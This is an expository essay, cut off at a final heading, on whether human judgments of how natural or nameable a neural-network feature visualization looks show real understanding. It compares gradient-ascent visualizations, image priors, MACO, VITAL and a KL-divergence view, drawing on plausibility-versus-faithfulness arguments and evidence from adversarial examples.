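# Can human perceptual judgments show whether an explanation of a neural network is understandable?

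## What it means to judge an explanation of a neural network by looking at it

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and computes a label, such as "Labrador retriever", through many layers of arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the numbers in those layers, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why two pictures get different labels. Interpretability research tries to explain how the network gets from pixels to label. For networks that handle images, many of the explanations are pictures. A researcher picks one component of the network, makes or finds a picture of what it responds to, and looks at it. Other people then judge the explanation by looking at whether the picture is clear, resembles something, or could pass for a photograph. Researchers disagree about whether such a judgment is evidence that anybody understands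 the network.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) examines unit 143 in the mixed4a layer of GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. A unit is a single component whose response researchers can measure, and its activation is the strength of that response to a given input. One computer-made picture that strongly activates this unit has two eyes and some downward-curving edges, and someone who sees only that picture will probably say it shows the top of a dog's head. The paper then presents further pictures made for the same unit but forced to differ from one another. Some have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upwards. These pictures made fur texture a better guess, which was broadly confirmed by photographs that activate the unit, including one of a spoon similar to dog fur in colour and texture.

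### Four claims in one verdict

The picture does look like a dog's head, but the remark of the person who called it one combines four claims: that the picture looks natural, that the person can name what is in it, that the name is true of the unit (dogs' heads activate it and most other things don't), and that the person can use the picture to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. The picture for unit 143 is easy to name, but the name is wrong for the unit, and anyone who relied on it would have wrongly predicted the unit's response to the spoon.

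In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure how far a name that comes readily to mind can be from an accurate one. Their example is neuron 162 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, another classifier. They obtained two names for it, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", from photographs that strongly activate it. They then gave each name to an image generator and fed the resulting pictures to the classifier. The pictures of curly coats activated the neuron at a rate of 0.98, and those of beards at 0.26. The generator's biases may have affected the result, but they probably don't explain so wide a gap. Both names came from the same kind of evidence, and nothing in the photographs showed that one was worse.

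A feature, meaning a pattern that one or more of a network's units represent, can also be easy to name but hard to locate in a new image, or the reverse. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed people pictures that explain a feature. Some participants had to describe the feature in words, while others had to click where they thought it would be active in a new photograph. When results were averaged over each network, click scores correlated with one of the two measures of description quality (0.84, across only six networks), so the distinction between naming and locating matters most for claims about a single feature.

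Even a correct name for a unit leaves out details. GoogLeNet has several units that respond to floppy ears, and according to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), they appear to differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. The name "floppy ear" fits all of these units, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

### Where the pictures come from

A layer of such a network applies the same set of detectors, called channels, at every position in the image. Its output is a three-dimensional block of numbers, called activations. Two dimensions give the position, and the third gives the channel. A unit can be a whole channel or a single neuron, which is one channel at one position.

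The simplest way to illustrate a unit is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most, called its natural examples. These are real and varied, but each photograph contains much more than whatever activates the unit. If every natural example shows a dog on a lawn, the viewer can't tell whether the dog or the lawn activates it.

Feature visualization makes a synthetic image instead. The activation $a(x)$ is a differentiable function of the pixels $x$, so a computer can work out how a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower it. Starting from random noise, it changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

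$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps for most of their images. This method is called gradient ascent. It works like the gradient descent used to train networks, except that it raises a value instead of lowering one and changes the picture while the network stays fixed.

Without constraints, the procedure produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit very strongly but doesn't look like anything recognizable. Researchers therefore add an image prior, which is a constraint or model that pushes the result towards natural images. Priors range from slight blurring to a second network trained on photographs. The strongest priors produce images that look most like photographs, but they also make it unclear which parts of the image come from the unit and which from the prior. When a visualization looks natural, this is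 partly because of the prior.

Single units have a further drawback, which is that some respond to several unrelated things. Unit 55 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the first network's activations into many features, few of them active at once. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write it as two steps. An encoder turns a list of activations $e$ into a longer list $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the original from it:

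$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat e = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Training keeps $\hat e$ close to $e$ and most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate feature, which researchers illustrate as they would a unit.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that features people cannot read would satisfy that objective equally well, and that features are named only after training, when a person or another model inspects the inputs on which each is most active. The autoencoders in Colin and colleagues' study had 3,840 or 7,680 features each, which makes a quick look at each feature attractive.

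### Three senses of "natural"

People who call a picture natural may mean any of three things. The first is statistical regularity, meaning that the picture has patterns common to photographs of any subject. *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics* explains that nearby points in a photograph tend to be similar because the surfaces of objects vary slowly, whereas in white noise every point is independent of its neighbours. The second is apparent realism, meaning that the picture looks to a person like a photograph of something real. The third is recognisable content, meaning that the person can tell what the picture shows, even if it has little or no realism, such as a child's drawing of a dog.

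A method can match a statistic of real photographs exactly and still produce an image that people can barely recognise. Vision scientists can make such images deliberately. Any image can be split into waves of different fineness, each with an amplitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its crests fall). *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* kept the amplitudes of natural images and randomised the phases, which preserves one of the standard statistics of natural images exactly. It also kept the phases and randomised the amplitudes, and the edges of objects largely survived. Participants in *Implicit Associations With Nature and Urban Environments* gave phase-scrambled photographs very low ratings for recognisability.

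Realism is relative to a set of images, as *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) points out. For example, a small handwritten digit from a standard test collection is unrealistic as a photograph of the world but perfectly realistic as a member of that collection. Raters who are asked to score "realism" without being told which set to use will have to choose one themselves.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

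Researchers now distinguish convincing explanations from true ones using terms that owe much to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does. The paper is about language software, but the terms also apply to pictures. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind in this case, because its plausibility stops the judge from doubting it.

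Plausibility also depends on who is judging. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms that convinces a layperson but not a doctor, who spots its flawed reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by judging the quality of an explanation, because anyone who knew the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human judgment therefore measures plausibility. This seems right for judgments based only on looking at the explanation, but people can also use an explanation to predict what a unit will do and then check the prediction against the network. This doesn't require them to grade the explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg list a similar task among the existing ways of comparing an explanation with a model's decisions. They do reject inferring faithfulness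 from a user's success at some other task. For example, a program could highlight random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though every highlight would give a false account of its decision.

Two of the four claims about unit 143, that the picture looks natural and that it is easy to name, are about plausibility. The claim that the name is true is about faithfulness. The claim about prediction concerns the person as well as the picture, and a faithful explanation is not enough to make it true. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which even fully correct explanations did not guarantee that participants could predict an AI's decisions.

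Researchers often measure plausibility and faithfulness with a single question. According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), they most often show human raters a feature's most activating examples and ask whether a description is a correct and plausible summary. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) objects that the rater never learns whether other things that fit the description also activate the unit, or what happens at lower activations. If the top examples for unit 143 had all been dogs' heads, raters would have given "dog's head" the highest rating.

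Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful one will probably never be found. "Dog fur" is not quite true of unit 143, given the spoon, but it is much closer than "dog's head".

### When a judgment can stand in for understanding

A perceptual judgment, meaning a person's verdict on how an image looks, is quicker and cheaper to collect than a measure of understanding, so it serves as a proxy, a measurable substitute for the quantity that matters. Medicine has long used proxies, and they can mislead. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* describes a trial of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack but led to more sudden deaths.

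A valid proxy must track its target across the different units, ways of making pictures, and viewers it will be used with. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* found that people's own ratings correlated with how well they predicted the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. This limits the ratings' usefulness, because researchers mostly want them in order to find out whether an explanation is good.

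The proxy must also keep tracking the target once people start optimising for it. The usual name for failure here is Goodhart's law, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give it a mathematical form. Let $G$ be the goal, $M$ the proxy, and $\xi$ the discrepancy between them, so that $M = G + \xi$. Optimisation means keeping only cases where $M$ exceeds a threshold $m$, and then raising $m$. The quantity to watch is $\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m]$, the average of the goal among the cases that survive. If $G$ and $\xi$ both follow bell curves and $G$ varies more than $\xi$, then

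$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \sim \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the variances of $G$ and $\xi$, and $c$ is their covariance. The goal keeps rising with the threshold, even though the correlation between goal and proxy among the surviving cases shrinks to nothing. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. In weak cases the goal stalls below its maximum. In strong ones it falls to its minimum, and they construct an example where $\xi$ occasionally takes enormous values and tends to be large when $G$ is small. The highest scores then come almost entirely from the discrepancy.

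For visualizations, $G$ would be what a viewer learns about the unit, and $M$ would be a rating of how natural the picture looks. One easily identified part of $\xi$ is the effect of a strong image prior, which can raise the rating without adding any information about the unit. Experiments are needed to determine which of these patterns the ratings follow. But a correlation between naturalness and understanding in earlier pictures would not show that the correlation holds for pictures from a method tuned for naturalness.

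The form of the question also matters. A rating, say from 1 to 5 for clarity, has no right answer, so nobody can say what score a person who learned nothing would give. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, instead used a forced choice with a right answer. They showed people pictures meant to explain a unit, then asked which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. Guessing gets half of these right on average, which gives a baseline for interpreting scores, although Colin and colleagues found that people can beat it somewhat by elimination, even with nearly uninformative pictures.

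### Three views

Some researchers hold that an explanation should look natural because people cannot interpret a picture that strays far from natural images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for images that activate a feature while staying as close to natural ones as possible. Others hold that an accurate explanation may look strange, since a network may learn patterns that "appear alien to us" (*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*). Still others hold that only successful prediction shows understanding. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard for the whole field, asking for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

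Experiments could address much of the disagreement between those who judge explanations by appearance and those who judge them by prediction. If more natural pictures help people predict a unit's responses, that partly justifies valuing naturalness. Otherwise, naturalness is mostly decoration. Experiments could also show whether people judge synthetic images accurately, whether a program could do the judging for them, how often a clear picture misrepresents what a unit does, and whether people who feel they have understood a unit can predict it. Prediction is also open to question as a proxy for understanding. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that results from a task of predicting an AI's answers did not carry over to a task where people made decisions with the AI's help. Those who would replace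 appearance with prediction still have to say which predictions, on which inputs, would count as understanding.

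## The case for requiring explanations to look natural

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for explaining a vision network's features with images close to natural ones. The first is that people are practised at reading such images. They can easily spot a snout or a wheel in a photograph but can rarely say anything useful about a field of coloured static. The second is that the network learned from photographs and will mostly be used to classify them, so most users want its response to photographs explained. Zhou and colleagues add that describing a feature in words instead can lose whatever is visible but hard to name.

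People who think explanations should look natural expect an unnatural picture to be hard to read and also to misrepresent the unit, by showing its response to something it will never receive as input in use. Misrepresentation is the more serious criticism, and some of the evidence for it comes from images that researchers optimised without constraints.

### Why unconstrained optimisation produces noise

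Without constraints, gradient ascent produces high-frequency noise, meaning detail that changes sharply from one pixel to the next. According to *Feature Visualization*, carefully tuning the step size doesn't remove this noise. If the optimisation runs for long enough, some of what the unit really detects tends to appear too, but the noise dominates.

Part of the cause is how these networks process images. Many layers move a small filter across the image in steps of two pixels or more, an operation called strided convolution. Suppose the filter is three pixels wide and moves along a row in steps of two. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it covers pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. When the computer works backwards from the activation to the pixels, pixels 3 and 5 each receive two contributions, so the gradient tends to alternate in strength along the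 row. In two dimensions this alternation makes a checkerboard, which gradient ascent adds to the image thousands of times. Olah and colleagues think this is an important part of the explanation but write that they don't fully understand why the patterns form.

They also link the patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. If the link is right, a high activation is poor evidence that a picture shows what the unit normally responds to. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, found the same problem in a model that predicts how regions of the human brain respond to images. The images they optimised for a face-responsive region had face-like features, but drove the predicted response about four times as high as a natural photograph of a face did. Bladon and Bent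 interpret these images as adversarial super-stimuli rather than typical examples of what the region prefers.

Newer networks have the same problem. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualised channels inside Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns noise into a picture over many steps. When they started without a plausible image, the optimisation collapsed into high-frequency noise on every channel in that comparison. Even with a plausible starting image, some single channels gave poor results. One channel produced butterfly shapes under one setting and noise under two others. Its activation reached 11.7, against a normal range of 2.5 to 3.5, so the optimiser had succeeded in raising the activation.

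### From weak priors to strong ones

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for unnaturalness. In place of the image with the highest activation $s(x)$, the computer looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; s(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is large for images that look unnatural by some measure and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. *Feature Visualization* arranges the known remedies, including some that don't use an explicit penalty, on a scale from weak to strong.

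Penalties on high frequencies are near the weak end. One penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image a little at every step has a similar effect. Both remove noise, but they also discourage real edges, since an edge is a sharp difference between neighbouring pixels. A filter that blurs within surfaces but not across edges helps slightly.

Another fairly weak remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that noise that depends on an exact arrangement of pixels doesn't keep growing. Small changes are enough. Olah and colleagues mostly used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5 per cent. These methods are still in use; *SALVE* (2025), for example, visualizes the features of a sparse autoencoder using random transformations and penalties on total variation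 and large pixel values.

Learned priors are much stronger. A researcher can train a second network to generate realistic images and search only among the images it can produce, or train a model to estimate how probable an image is and then adjust an image to raise both that probability and the activation. The strongest prior is to use natural examples instead of synthesizing images.

Olah and colleagues report that weak priors are less likely to bring in things that merely accompany what the unit detects, such as the lawn under a dog, but produce images that have less to do with how the network behaves in use. Strong priors reverse this. Zhou and colleagues show that every choice on the scale involves assumptions. Maximising $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $\exp(s(x) - \lambda R(x))$. The penalty therefore amounts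 to assuming that, before anyone considers the unit, images have probabilities proportional to $\exp(-\lambda R(x))$. Penalising total variation, for example, assumes that the smoothest images are the most common, and tends to produce oversmoothed pictures.

Zhou and colleagues generated images for one feature while also rewarding a match to a fixed caption, which they scored with CLIP, a model that measures how well images and texts fit together. Across four images, the caption score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed a great deal, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They present this as a reason not to mix an outside task into an explanation, but it bears on priors in general. Very different images can activate a feature almost equally, so something other than the feature has to determine which one is generated. A defender of naturalness can reply that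 the statistics of the images the network was trained on are the least arbitrary basis for that choice.

### The spectrum of natural images

Those statistics include one that is simple enough to impose directly. In photographs of natural scenes, the amplitude $A$ of the waves that make up the image falls as their spatial frequency $f$, or fineness, goes up:

$$A(f) \propto \frac{1}{f^{\alpha}}$$

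*Nature in motion* reports that $\alpha$ is typically between 0.8 and 1.6, averaging about 1.2. At 1.2, waves ten times as fine have about 1/16 of the amplitude and, because energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, about 1/250 of the energy. Unconstrained visualizations deviate greatly from this pattern.

People's eyes seem to have adapted to the rule. According to the same paper, experiments have consistently found that visual sensitivity peaks for patterns with natural slopes and falls for steeper or shallower ones. This only partly supports the claim that people are better at reading natural images, because someone can be sensitive to a pattern without understanding what a picture explains.

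The rule also has exceptions. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* describes a class of medical images whose spectra are "highly unnatural". If a network were trained on such images, adjusting its visualizations towards the spectrum of landscapes would make them less like its training data.

Amplitude measures how much fine and coarse detail an image has, but contains very little information about where anything is. An edge forms where waves of many frequencies change together. Shifting their phases misaligns the waves and removes the edge, whereas changing their amplitudes leaves it in place. This is why phase-scrambled photographs are so hard to recognise, while those with randomised amplitudes largely keep their edges.

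This also has an exception. In *Different symmetries, different mechanisms*, researchers swapped the phases and amplitudes of symmetric patterns with those of random ones. Mirror and radial symmetry depended on the phases, but the symmetry of patterns that repeat many times along a line depended on the amplitudes, because regular repetition concentrates a pattern's energy in a few frequencies.

### MACO: fix the amplitudes, optimise the phases

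Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, based a method on these facts. They first used Olah and colleagues' approach to make ten visualizations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, a type of network newer than GoogLeNet. On average, the visualizations had much more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues didn't see this in older networks, and they suggest it may be why Olah and colleagues' approach fails on modern ones, no matter how many random transformations one applies.

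Their method, MACO, removes the optimiser's freedom to add high-frequency energy. It computes the average amplitude (which they call magnitude) of every wave over a set of natural images, once, and keeps those values fixed. The optimiser can change only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[s\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\big]$$

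Here $r$ holds the fixed amplitudes, $\varphi$ holds the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves into an image. The transformation $\tau$ crops the image at random, keeping about a quarter of it on average, and adds a little random noise. At each of 256 steps, the computer builds the image from the current phases, applies $\tau$, measures the activation and adjusts the phases to raise it. There is no $\lambda$ to tune. MACO also records which parts of the image the optimisation worked on most and makes the rest transparent.

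*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) adopts MACO on the grounds that its constraint keeps images within the natural image distribution. This overstates what the constraint does, since a phase-scrambled photograph can satisfy it perfectly and still look like fog. MACO guarantees only that one image statistic is typical of natural images, which isn't enough to make an image realistic or its content recognisable.

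Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO one after another and visualized the output units of a transformer called FlexiViT. They measured the logit, which is the network's raw score for the intended class, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is the distance between a set of synthetic images and a set of real ones in a network's internal representation. A lower FID means the synthetic images are closer to photographs.

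| Version | Logit | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 5.12 | 211.0 |
| Without transparency | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| Also without cropping | 8.18 | 299.2 |
| Also without noise | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| Older method, with its transformations | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| Older method, without them | 12.4 | 312.5 |

Removing transparency changes almost nothing. Also removing the cropping and noise more than doubles the logit and raises FID from 211 to 324. Fel and colleagues conclude there is a trade-off, in which images close to natural ones don't necessarily activate the unit most.

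The table also shows that fixing the amplitudes helps only in combination with cropping and noise. The version without cropping or noise still has fixed amplitudes, but its FID is slightly worse than that of the older method without transformations. The trade-off between logit and FID also depends on the method. Full MACO improves on both, with a higher logit and a lower FID than the older method with its transformations.

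Fel and colleagues caution that "generating realistic images does not necessarily imply effective explanation", and that a visualization may have to leave the natural spectrum to reveal that a network relies on something spurious. The exception for repeating patterns suggests how this could happen. If a unit responded to a fine, regular grid, such as the mesh of a screen, most of what identifies the grid would be in its amplitudes, which MACO can't change.

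### VITAL: match the activations of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) drops the goal of maximising activation and starts from reference images instead. It uses random photographs of the class for an output unit, and the patches of photographs most relevant to the unit for one inside the network. It then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several earlier layers have the same distribution as those of the references.

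VITAL sorts the activations from the synthetic image and the reference photographs, then pairs the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. Suppose a channel has four positions, where the synthetic image gives activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7, and the photographs give sorted values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The targets for the four positions are then 0.9, 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The average squared difference is about 0.18, and nearly all of it comes from the third and fourth positions. The synthetic image has the pattern in three places and real photographs have it in one, so the optimiser removes the extra copies. Methods that maximise activation don't penalise extra copies, and they often fill the canvas with repeated eyes or beaks.

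Matching everything in the references would bring the lawn under the dog back into the image. To prevent this, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by a relevance score, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit they are explaining. In one of their examples, a unit that detects ears sits above two channels, one active on the ears and the other on the background. Only the ears get a high relevance score, so most of the background disappears from the image.

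VITAL's images aren't photorealistic. Görgün and colleagues compare some of them to paintings by Édouard Manet and argue that the lack of realism does no harm, because a viewer can still tell what a painting shows. ResNet-50 also assigned the intended class to 99.9 per cent of VITAL's class visualizations but only 29 per cent of MACO's, even though MACO directly maximises the score for that class. Görgün and colleagues found that the other methods seem to add irrelevant features that lead the network to a different class. This is good evidence that a picture can score highly for one unit while the network as a whole classifies it as something else.

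Görgün and colleagues reject generative priors because the resulting images reflect the generator as well as the network. A milder form of this objection applies to VITAL. It builds its image of a unit from the statistics of photographs that already activate that unit, so it will tend to miss anything those photographs lack. It can still reveal unexpected features that the network relies on, if those features look natural. One of its visualizations suggests that ResNet-50 recognises pineapples partly through a unit that responds to collections of fruit, probably because many training photographs show pineapples in such collections.

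### Naturalness as a formula

MACO and VITAL each pick some property of photographs and impose it. Zhou and colleagues ask what the best compromise between activation and naturalness would be in general. They describe an explanation of a feature as a whole distribution of images, $q$, from which one can draw examples. The distribution of natural images is $p$. They want the average activation under $q$ to reach some level $m$, and they want $q$ to stay as close to $p$ as that allows. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written here for a finite list of images:

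$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

It is zero when $q$ and $p$ are identical and grows as $q$ puts weight on images that are rare under $p$.

The solution takes a few lines. To minimise the divergence while holding the average activation at $m$ and the total probability at 1, attach a multiplier to each condition, $\beta$ for the activation and $\nu$ for the total, and set the derivative with respect to each $q(x)$ to zero:

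$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + 1 - \beta s(x) + \nu = 0$$

Solving for $q(x)$ gives $p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$ times a factor that is the same for every image. That factor has to make the probabilities add up to 1, so

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

The divergence is strictly convex, so this minimum is unique. Requiring a higher average activation makes $\beta$ larger. If ordinary photographs already reach the level $m$ on average, $\beta$ is zero and $q$ equals $p$.

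Suppose there are only three images in the world, and $\beta = 1$:

| Image | $p$ | $s$ | $p\,e^{s}$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of the feature | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Faint trace | 0.09 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Strong example | 0.01 | 5 | 1.48 | 0.49 |

Each value in the last column is the value before it divided by that column's total, 3.05. The strong example's share of images rises from 1 per cent to about half, and the average activation rises from 0.23 to 2.87. At $\beta = 2$, the strong example's share would be 97 per cent.

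A pattern of static might activate the feature at 50, ten times as strongly as anything else, but never occur among natural images. Its $p$ would be 0, and 0 multiplied by $e^{50}$ is still 0, so it would never appear in the explanation, whatever its score or the value of $\beta$. This method therefore can't reveal that a feature responds far more to static than to any photograph.

The static is completely excluded only if its probability is exactly zero. If its probability were $10^{-20}$, its weight would be about 52 and it would make up about 94 per cent of the explanation. In practice nobody knows $p$, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on images in its place. At each step of generation, they estimate the finished picture, work out how to raise the feature's activation in it, and adjust the picture slightly in that direction. The images an explanation can contain therefore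 depend on what the diffusion model can produce.

Sampling from $q$ avoids the problems of two rival methods. Photographs selected for exceeding an activation threshold tend to bunch just above it when strong activations are rarer than weak ones, and a slightly different threshold can bring in a different set of pictures. An image optimised to activate the feature as strongly as possible is a single extreme case and may be nothing like the images that usually activate it. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, for the same average activation, $q$ is always at least as close to natural images as the thresholded set.

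Zhou and colleagues treat that theorem as a statement about interpretability because they use closeness to $p$ as the mathematical stand-in for interpretability. The proof establishes closeness, but they assume that closeness helps people understand the feature, and no theorem of this kind could support that assumption. They acknowledge this gap, stating that interpretability "is not equivalent to visual realism" and that what matters is whether people can understand the form in which the model's behaviour is expressed. They also warn that a natural-image prior may favour plausible-looking pictures and miss evidence that is unnatural but relevant to the model.

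Zhou and colleagues also discuss what to do when a network's raw data mean little to people. In seismic imaging, for example, computers reconstruct a map of the ground from recorded waves, and Zhou and colleagues would measure naturalness against the maps, not the recordings. The case for naturalness rested on two facts, that people can read natural images and that the network was trained on them. Both are true of photographs, but seismic recordings mean little to people even when a network is trained on them. By choosing the maps, Zhou and colleagues give priority to what people can read.

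### Do visualizations activate the same units as photographs?

Researchers can directly test the charge that unnatural pictures misrepresent the network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) reasoned that if a visualization explains how a network processes photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same units along the way as those photographs do. They tested this on Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), with visualizations made by the method of Olah and colleagues. They chose the output units because each has a known purpose.

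In every layer they computed the rank correlation between the activations caused by two images, which is high when the same units are relatively active for both. They did this for visualizations and photographs of the same class ($\rho_{\text{vis}}$), for pairs of photographs of the same class ($\rho_{\text{same}}$), and for pairs of photographs of different classes ($\rho_{\text{diff}}$). They then put the results on a common scale:

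$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

The similarity is 1 if a cat visualization resembles cat photographs as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. In an invented example, if cat photographs had a correlation of 0.21 with the visualization, 0.30 with each other and 0.20 with aeroplane photographs, the similarity would be 0.1.

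Similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. A full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years to compute, so Geirhos and colleagues used ten randomly chosen classes with ten visualizations each.

The earliest layers probably matter least. They respond to edges and colours, which photographs of every class contain, so the gap between the two baselines can be small there, which makes the scaled result less informative. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in such low-level features. They object to differences in the middle and later layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units that respond to parts of objects and more complex things. A cat visualization that activates the cat unit but not the intermediate units that cat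 photographs activate is a poor guide to how the network recognises cats.

This is the best support for requiring naturalness. It doesn't depend on anyone's taste in pictures, and the fault appears when a standard method is applied to an unmodified network. But the evidence covers only one network's output units and one way of making visualizations, and it supports a narrower requirement than it may seem to. Geirhos and colleagues call their check necessary but not sufficient, and compare it to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but can't show that the patient is healthy. An ordinary photograph of a cat would score about 1, since photographs of the same class set the top of the scale, but a viewer still couldn't tell from it whether the unit responds to the ears, the fur or the sofa.

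The check also compares images with photographs using the network's internal representations, so its results can differ from what a person sees. Görgün and colleagues plotted how ResNet-50 represents real photographs of five dog breeds in its second-to-last layer, then added synthetic images. Those from DeepInversion, a method that also matches statistics from inside the network, landed among the real photographs of the correct breed, but the researchers found it hard to recognise a dog in them.

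## The case that an accurate explanation may look strange

The DeepInversion images suggest that an accurate explanation may look strange. The argument is that networks can use patterns people don't notice, so an accurate picture of what drives a network has to show those patterns. An image prior that removes them would make the picture easier to read but less accurate.

### Patterns that predict labels but mean nothing to people

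Good evidence that networks use such patterns comes from work on adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature more broadly than usual, as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$ is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an adversary has made the worst alteration $\delta$ from some permitted set $\Delta$:

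$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label of ordinary photographs, but a tiny change to the pixels can make it indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards features only for predicting the label, so it doesn't favor ears or a tail over an equally predictive pattern of faint specks.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. They picked a new class for each training image, altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned that class, and changed the label to match. A person might see a clear photograph of a dog labeled "cat". They then trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

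| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small images in ten classes, so guessing would get about 10 per cent. Under the fixed rule, every dog might be labelled a cat, so a network that had learned only from visible shapes would label the dogs in the test as cats and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7 per cent, so it must have learned a good deal from the slight alterations, which must resemble something in ordinary photographs. Random relabelling is slightly weaker evidence, because Gabriel Goh found that visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy it produced.

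Ilyas and colleagues argue that priors like those in *Feature Visualization*, which they cite, "actually hide features that are 'meaningful' and predictive to standard models". They conclude that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, we shouldn't expect its explanations to be both readable and faithful. But their experiment doesn't measure how much any particular unit relies on these features, which could vary a great deal.

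*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival account of adversarial examples. It attributes them to superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units. If so, some of the static in a visualization could be interference between features rather than a useful pattern. An accurate picture would still have to include this static, because it changes the activation.

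### Images that a network treats as photographs

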